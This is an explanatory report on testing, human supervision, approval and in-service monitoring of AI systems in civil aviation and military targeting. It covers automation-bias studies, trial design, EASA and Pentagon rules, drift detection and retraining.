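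Three other measures did not clearly help. Students who were taught that they must verify every instruction still followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, and the difference from the usual training could be due to chance. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no detectable difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, so this was not a test of a well-practised airline crew. However, Skitka reports that a parallel NASA simulation with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that adding a second person halves the errors.

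*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. It also warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Such standards would be more useful if they required operators to catch planted errors as well as answer questions about the system's limits.

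Explanations make people more comfortable with an aid, which isn't always a benefit. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested an aid that suggests how to keep aircraft apart. The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors of air traffic controllers, and ten students near the end of their training. One version of the aid showed only the suggested paths, while another added a coloured map of the safe and unsafe alternatives. Measurements of brain activity indicated that the map reduced mental workload, and both groups were more willing to use the version with the map. Neither result shows that participants became better at spotting a bad suggestion. Greater willingness to use an aid may lead to more errors when the aid is wrong, and *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which explanations led some users to defer blindly.

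An explanation is more promising if it gives people a fact they can check. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two AI agents direct traffic in a simulated sector, on displays that marked the aircraft each agent considered relevant. One agent treated a faster aircraft as at risk of catching up with a slower one. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots and judged the agent overcautious. They could judge this from their own knowledge, without relying on the agent's reasoning. The study collected comments but did not measure how often controllers caught errors, so it supports the idea without showing how large the benefit is.

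The evidence for confidence displays is weak. In a small experiment on simulated X-ray screening, people who saw graded alarms did best when the aid was 80% reliable and worse when it was 90% reliable. People who saw yes-or-no alarms kept improving as the aid became more reliable.

Planted errors might keep operators alert, but the effect may fade. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested drivers in a simulated car that drove itself under certain conditions. The drivers' trust dropped after the automation failed, then fully recovered. They watched the road more closely only during the failure. A single dramatic failure in initial training is therefore unlikely to keep an operator alert for months. Regular exercises with a few planted errors seem better, as long as trainers also check that operators haven't begun to reject correct outputs.

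Better evidence supports asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer. In laboratory searches of simulated mammograms, people who looked through each image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer targets than those who saw the marks at once, and they raised no more false alarms. Participants in the aircraft-identification studies also answered first, which may partly explain why even members of the public followed wrong advice far less often there than the students did in the flying task, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

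The main drawback of having people search before they consult the machine is the time it takes. An analyst reviewing sonar images or a planned strike has that time, but an air-defence operator with nine seconds for each track does not, and neither does a pilot close to the ground. In those cases, an independent sensor has to provide the check instead.

### A supervision trial

Because no remedy works reliably in every setting, each system needs its own trial with its own users. Suppose commanders want an operator and a target-recognition aid together to miss no more than 2% of vehicles, and the aid alone misses 5%. Testers could split the 2% equally, allowing 1% for vehicles that both miss and 1% for vehicles that the aid finds but the operator dismisses. The operator must then catch at least 80% of the aid's misses and dismiss no more than 1 in 95 of its correct detections.

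The smallest trial that could support the 80% claim has 14 planted misses, and operators must catch them all. Operators who catch 90% of misses would fail this test about three times in four. With 100 planted misses, the testers can let operators overlook up to 13. Operators who catch only 80% would then pass less than 5% of the time, and those who catch 90% would pass about 88% of the time.

To keep the errors rare, testers can spread them over 50 operators, who each work two sessions as long as a normal shift. Each session contains 20 vehicles among hundreds of other images, and the aid misses an average of one, which matches its real miss rate of 5%. The number of misses should vary between sessions, from none to two or three, so that operators can't relax after finding the first. Operators should know that the aid makes errors, as they would in service, but not how many to expect.

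The planted misses should be ones that the aid made in earlier tests. If testers delete labels at random, most of the unlabelled vehicles will be easy to see and the operators will look better than they are. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of advice for avoiding collisions between ships, took a similar precaution by making the aid err more often on harder problems, because real automation is likely to do the same.

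The trial also needs to include civilian vehicles wrongly labeled "target", and the limit for these errors should be stricter. The table is based on the assumption that operators must stop at least 95% of these errors.

| What testers count | Total in the trial | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles missed by the aid that the operator also fails to report in time | 100 | 13 |
| Correct detections that the operator dismisses | 1,900 | 12 |
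| Wrong "target" labels that the operator accepts | 100 | 1 |

Testers must set the deadline for each response before the trial, based on how much time the weapon and the situation allow for a decision. A correct answer after the deadline counts as a failure. Testers should also check each operator's results, because the limits assume that errors are independent. If five operators account for 10 of the 13 failures, those five are barely supervising the machine, which can't be seen from the average.

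Some compromises are reasonable in research but not in a trial that decides whether to release a system. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice for medical emergencies, gave each participant nine right recommendations and three wrong ones, aiming for enough errors to measure over-reliance without making people distrust the system. A 25% error rate is useful for comparing two displays with few participants, but a trial at that rate can't measure how often people would catch an error they meet once a month.

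No trial of very rare failures can be fully realistic. If a landing aid fails once in 10,000 approaches, most pilots in a realistic simulation would never see a failure. Testers can instead give each pilot one surprise failure after a long series of normal approaches. If 60 pilots all recover in time, the result supports a claim that at least 95% of pilots would. That claim is probably optimistic, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

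The aid should not be released if any result exceeds its limit in the table, or if operators using the aid miss as many vehicles as the aid alone or as other operators who search the same images without it. The sonar aid would probably have failed the comparison with unaided operators. After a failure, the developer can change the display, the training or the operator's task and repeat the trial with new operators and new images. The developer can also stop counting the operator as a safeguard, but then the aid has to meet the 2% limit by itself.

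## Approving the system and watching it in service

After the tests and trials, someone other than the developer has to decide whether the results are good enough. In civil aviation, an authority such as EASA or the FAA makes this decision, and it neither builds the system nor profits from it. A military approves its own weapons, so the reviewers belong to the same organisation as the people who want to use the weapons. In both fields the decision needs revisiting, because conditions in service will gradually become less like those in the tests.

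### Aviation rules still in draft

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, automatic logs, human oversight and robustness. Most of these do not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. The Act does not cover systems built only for military use.

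EASA responded with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the specifications should support AI in the aviation domains that Article 108 covers and give other domains a framework to adopt later. EASA planned to follow this with a second proposal that applies the general specifications to individual domains, but the notice gives no date.

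| Document | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for AI in aviation | Proposal |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance for AI Levels 1 to 3 | Draft, with comments due by 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing learned functions | Draft, with a target date of 31 December |
| FAA's AI safety roadmap | Principles for a step-by-step approach | Published in 2024 |

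Proposed Issue 03 is the last concept paper in EASA's current plan for AI. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. EASA still has to consolidate the draft after the comments, and even the final version will be non-binding guidance.

The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has slipped to the end of 2026, seven years after SAE and EUROCAE set up their committee. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of that committee, lists separate reports on human factors and information security for the same date. Supporting information, worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, so a developer who adopts the standard as soon as it appears would work without its official examples for about six months. EASA and the FAA each had to recognise DO-178C before applicants could rely on it, and they would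 have to do the same for the new standard once it is published.

In its roadmap, the FAA treats a model with frozen weights differently from one that keeps learning in service. It also favours starting with uses where an error does little harm and extending approval as experience grows. This gradual approach is a sensible way to train inspectors and find flaws in the process, but experience with one function transfers poorly to another. For example, a million hours of reading runway signs correctly would be no evidence of how often a landing detector misses a runway in haze.

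### How far approval has got

So far, researchers have fitted learned functions into the existing assurance process only up to DAL C. Christensen and colleagues' review of the field names no learned function that an authority has approved for flight. The runway-sign classifier they cite and Daedalean's landing system in EASA's worked example are both research demonstrations. Test flights prove less than approval does, because a safety pilot can take over and the aircraft carries no paying passengers.

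An applicant can seek approval before final rules exist. Where existing rules don't cover a new technology, EASA and the FAA can write special conditions for one design, and the applicant then shows that the design meets them. This works for a few projects, but applicants negotiate the requirements separately for each one, so two similar detectors could face different tests.

The applicant can organise the evidence as an assurance case, a tree with a safety claim at the top, smaller claims below it and test results or proofs at the bottom. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work that drew up such a case for an ACAS Xu network with a correcting table. A simplified version might look like this:

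1. The system gives the specified advisory in every situation it covers.
2. The full lookup table is the specification, and engineers have validated it.
3. The network and its stored corrections together agree with that table.
4. The version on the aircraft is the version that engineers checked.

If claims 2 to 4 hold, claim 1 follows. A runway detector has no table for claim 2, so its case must rely on a statement such as "it misses at most 1% of runways in these conditions". An inspector can accept such a statement for an aid whose failure is minor. For a catastrophic failure condition, the same argument tree would also need a monitor or an independent sensor on another branch.

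### Approving a weapon

Lawyers review a new weapon before it enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this review in countries that have joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A weapon that confuses ambulances with army trucks at dusk might be lawful against ships far out at sea but unlawful in a town, so the lawyers need error rates for each condition as well as an average.

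The US Department of Defense also requires two senior reviews of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, its 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
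| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Displays, procedures and training have been shown to allow for it |
| Testing | A plan for realistic tests | Results from realistic tests, including possible enemy action |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |
| Later problems | No separate check | Monitoring is in place, and engineers can correct the system quickly |

Neither stage has a numerical pass mark. The directive requires officials to oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but sets none itself. It also states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so reviewers have to weigh wrong attacks against the military disadvantage of holding fire.

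Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them from fast or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment such as missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

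The target-recognition aid is a semi-autonomous weapon, so it falls under the first exemption. A system like Patriot in automatic mode would probably fall under the second, which depends on the weapon's intended targets being equipment. The Patriot crews in 2003 also believed that they were firing at missiles. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, but not a decision by three senior officials from outside the project. The second exemption makes sense for a ship's last defence against missiles, which doesn't need a new policy debate for every model. It deals less well with risk, because a crewed aircraft can be mislabelled as equipment.

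The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. Commanders also need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way its exemption does not cover. This matters for a drone that could be made autonomous by changing its settings.

In Britain, JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers AI throughout defence and makes named senior officers responsible for its ethical risks. The directive applies to a recognition aid because the aid contains AI, no matter who selects the target. This closes the gap that the first American exemption leaves, but reviewers must divide their attention among far more systems, many of them harmless.

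### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

In June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that the memorandum also speeds up military adoption of AI and bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed. The ban protects troops from a supplier switching off a system during a war, but a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault has to persuade the military to withdraw the model.

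The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. The 2023 text is therefore still the best public guide to the policy, and outsiders can't tell what a rewrite would change.

Supporters of an update argue mainly that technology changes quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy outdated in six months and that the United States must be able to answer what its adversaries introduce (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Pentagon has made a similar case for counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo that aims to reform the lengthy approval process for these weapons. Slow approval leaves troops exposed to drones while they wait for them.

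Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that the department will move too fast and that taking people out of the decision to kill will make it easier to go to war. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Staff at a headquarters would then face the same problem as the air-defence operator, who has nine seconds per track.

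The 2023 directive permits autonomous weapons and lets a commander exercise the required judgment before launch, so it does not keep a human operator "in the loop", although a defence official assured NOTUS that it does. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous update as a Pentagon official, is less worried than Gallego. He says the current version can already accommodate new technology, and he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable for failures that endanger the mission, but it is less reassuring for errors that harm civilians, because a unit can make those even when the weapon works as intended.

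### The defence bill for 2027

An official can change a directive by signing a new one, which is the main argument for putting its protections into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its June draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would make the existing review process law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also require the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its supporters were not trying to stop autonomous weapons. It would give the operational test office a larger role, in the same year that the Pentagon proposed to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

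Outside groups wanted Congress to do more. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for robust guardrails in the bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. Wilbanks and Chappell's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) found that the proposals before Congress left important gaps in civilian protection. Horowitz also saw value in a law that makes people central to decisions about force.

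On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, based on its own June version and the one the House passed in July. It is still unclear whether this text keeps the provisions on human judgment and the incident repository. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no heading on either subject under procurement or under research and testing. The provisions could be in a later part, like section 1061 of the 2026 law, which increased Congress's oversight of autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare.

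The testing part has relevant headings. Section 212 concerns the deputy directors of the operational test office and the "availability of annual reports", which may be a response to the removal of those reports from public view. Section 218 concerns an alternative route for testing some programmes. Section 217 sets up a "test and evaluation repository", but this belongs to the centre that manages test ranges and is probably not the incident repository from the Senate draft. None of this was law on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version that day.

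### What to record in service

The Department of Defense requires a monitoring regime before it fields an autonomous weapon. The regime must be able to detect changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the way people use the system. Detecting such changes requires records, so the log for each use of a runway detector, for example, should contain the model's version, the time and place, the output and its confidence score, the monitor's decision and what the pilot did next.

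Storing every image is often impractical. At ten images a second and 2 megabytes each, a one-minute approach produces 1.2 gigabytes. A developer could keep one image a second, plus all the images around a rejection or a pilot's takeover. But this log would contain few of the most dangerous errors, the ones that neither the monitor nor the pilot noticed. The developer should also keep a random sample of ordinary approaches and use the aircraft's recorded position to check the boxes afterwards.

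Errors are harder to count in weapons systems because units may never learn what a target was. A vehicle that burned under netting may have been a tank or a tractor, and a vehicle that the aid missed leaves no record. Units can review drone footage from after a strike, compare it with other intelligence and mark the result as "unknown" where they can't tell. If they count unknown targets as correct, the error rate will look better where evidence is scarce.

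Incident reports add information that logs lack, such as a pilot's account of a confusing alert. European law already requires serious occurrences in civil aviation to be reported, normally within 72 hours, even when nobody was hurt. Military reporting also needs a way to get findings back to the crews, which did not exist for Patriot's test findings.

An incident repository should also record how often units use each system. Five wrong labels would be alarming in 50 engagements but a very good result in 50,000. The Senate draft lists failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, but not how often each system is used.

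### Telling drift from chance

Drift is a change in conditions or data that makes earlier test results a poor guide to present performance. For example, an airport may install new runway lights, or an air force may start flying from snow-covered bases. A rise in rejected outputs can be an early sign of drift if it is too large to be due to chance.

Suppose that a runway detector's monitor normally rejects 2 outputs per 1,000 flights, and that in the latest 1,000 flights it rejects 9. If rejections are rare and independent, the probability of exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution:

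P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the expected number of rejections, 2. The probabilities of 0 to 8 rejections add up to 0.99976, so chance alone would produce 9 or more in about 0.02% of such periods, or roughly one in 4,200.

The result is strong evidence that something changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. If all nine rejections came from one aircraft, they are not independent, and the first step is to clean its camera. If they came from one airport, its lights or markings may have changed. If the airline has just started flying to places outside the ODD, the monitor is working as intended and the problem is in the flight planning.

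An analyst who looks in enough places will also find unlikely results. If 200 airports each have 1,000 flights a month, they produce 2,400 monthly counts a year, and one of those counts would reach 9 rejections by chance about every two years. The developer should set the alarm level before looking at the data. An alarm set at 5 rejections would go off by chance in about 5% of periods. That is tolerable for a single fleet total, but across 200 airports it would produce around ten false alarms a month.

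Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the true rejection rate doubles from 2 to 4 per 1,000 flights, an alarm set at 6 rejections has only a 21% chance of going off in the next 1,000 flights. Over 10,000 flights, the expected number of rejections rises from 20 to 40, and an alarm set at 31 has about a 94% chance of going off. A large airline fleet can collect that many flights in days. A military with thirty drones may need a year, and the enemy's methods will have changed again by then.

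A lack of rejections can also be a warning, because a broken monitor rejects nothing. If six rejections are expected in 3,000 flights, a working monitor would produce none only about 0.25% of the time. Even a working monitor may not reject more inputs when the detector gets worse. The unfamiliar-input monitor described earlier missed most of the errors that blur caused, so counting its rejections would have revealed little of that problem. The random sample of ordinary approaches is better protection against this kind of failure.

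### Skills that fade

The skills of the people who supervise the system can also decline. A pilot who lets the autopilot land every day gets less practice at landing, and an analyst who always sees the aid's labels first gets less practice at searching. For this reason, the FAA has encouraged airlines since 2013 to give pilots regular opportunities to fly manually.

In the supervision trial described earlier, operators had to catch 80% of the aid's misses, which left 1% of vehicles overlooked by both the aid and the operators. If two years of routine reduce the catch rate to 60%, that share rises to 2%, even though the model and its test score haven't changed. Adding the 1% that operators may wrongly dismiss gives 3%, which exceeds the commanders' limit of 2%.

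The model's logs would not show this. Units have to measure it separately, for example by having operators search a fresh set of images without the aid every six months, and by adding to ordinary sessions a few targets the aid is known to miss. If the results get worse, more unaided practice is the obvious first remedy. A unit that can't spare the time should stop counting the operator as a full safeguard.

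### What a retrained model has to repeat

When monitoring reveals a problem, the developer often retrains the model. Suppose the old version missed 50 of 1,000 vehicles and the new one misses 40. The new version might find 25 vehicles the old one missed but miss 15 that the old one found. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The developer should also examine the 15 new misses closely, because crews have learned where the old version fails and won't expect them.

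How much testing to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights only | Proofs, stress tests, a test set with new images, a check on the onboard computer, and field trials in every condition |
| New camera | All of the above, after new data requirements and new images |
| Wider operating conditions, such as night | All tests in the new conditions and in their combinations with the old ones |
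| New display or alert | The supervision trial |
| Permission to act without approval | The whole system, plus the senior review if the weapon becomes autonomous |

After a network is retrained, proofs about a trusted backup stay valid, but engineers have to rebuild any monitor that checks the values inside the network's last layer, because those values change. They also have to repeat at least part of the supervision trial, with planted misses that come from the new version.

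The Department of Defense applies a similar idea to weapons, based on their operating states, such as searching, tracking, waiting for approval and engaging. After the first operational test, changes need tests to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse. A new or revised state needs its own tests. If the permitted steps between states change, for instance so that a drone can go straight from tracking to engaging, the whole system may have to return to operational testing.

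### When updates have to take days

Civil aviation can usually ground an aircraft or switch off a function while engineers work on a fix. In a war, however, the enemy may change its camouflage every week, and an outdated model may be as dangerous as an untested one. The directive therefore requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data.

But the directive also requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon changes so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. One listed reason is that the enemy's expected countermeasures are substantially different. A new type of decoy could therefore require a review just when troops most want the update. Whether it does depends largely on the meaning of "substantially", which the directive doesn't define, and the units that want the update have an interest in reading the word narrowly.

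Testing takes time even without the review. The field trial in the earlier example had 640 trials, which take 16 days at 40 a day. In three days testers can complete 120, and if all of them succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.5%. The 300 trials needed for a bound of 1% would take until the eighth day. Computers can test the update on hundreds of thousands of stored images overnight, which is a good way to check whether it has broken something that used to work. But those images show the old camouflage, so they are a poor test of whether the update works against the new decoys.

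Developers of civil systems face a milder form of this conflict. Christensen and colleagues note that machine learning involves repeated cycles of data and training, while aviation standards call for documents and approvals at fixed stages. Researchers have proposed faster cycles with automated checks that would still satisfy certification requirements. Automation helps most with tests that run on a computer, but it can't shorten test flights in real conditions such as haze.

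A commander can accept weaker evidence for a few days if the weapon is allowed to do less. The retrained model could first run only as an aid in a smaller permitted area, with an operator approving every target from a separate video feed and a cap of three engagements before a review. Where crews can confirm what each vehicle was, every use adds a trial under current conditions. After 300 trials without an error, the commander has a basis for relaxing the limits. The old version should stay loaded so that crews can return to it within minutes if the new one starts labelling tractors as tanks.
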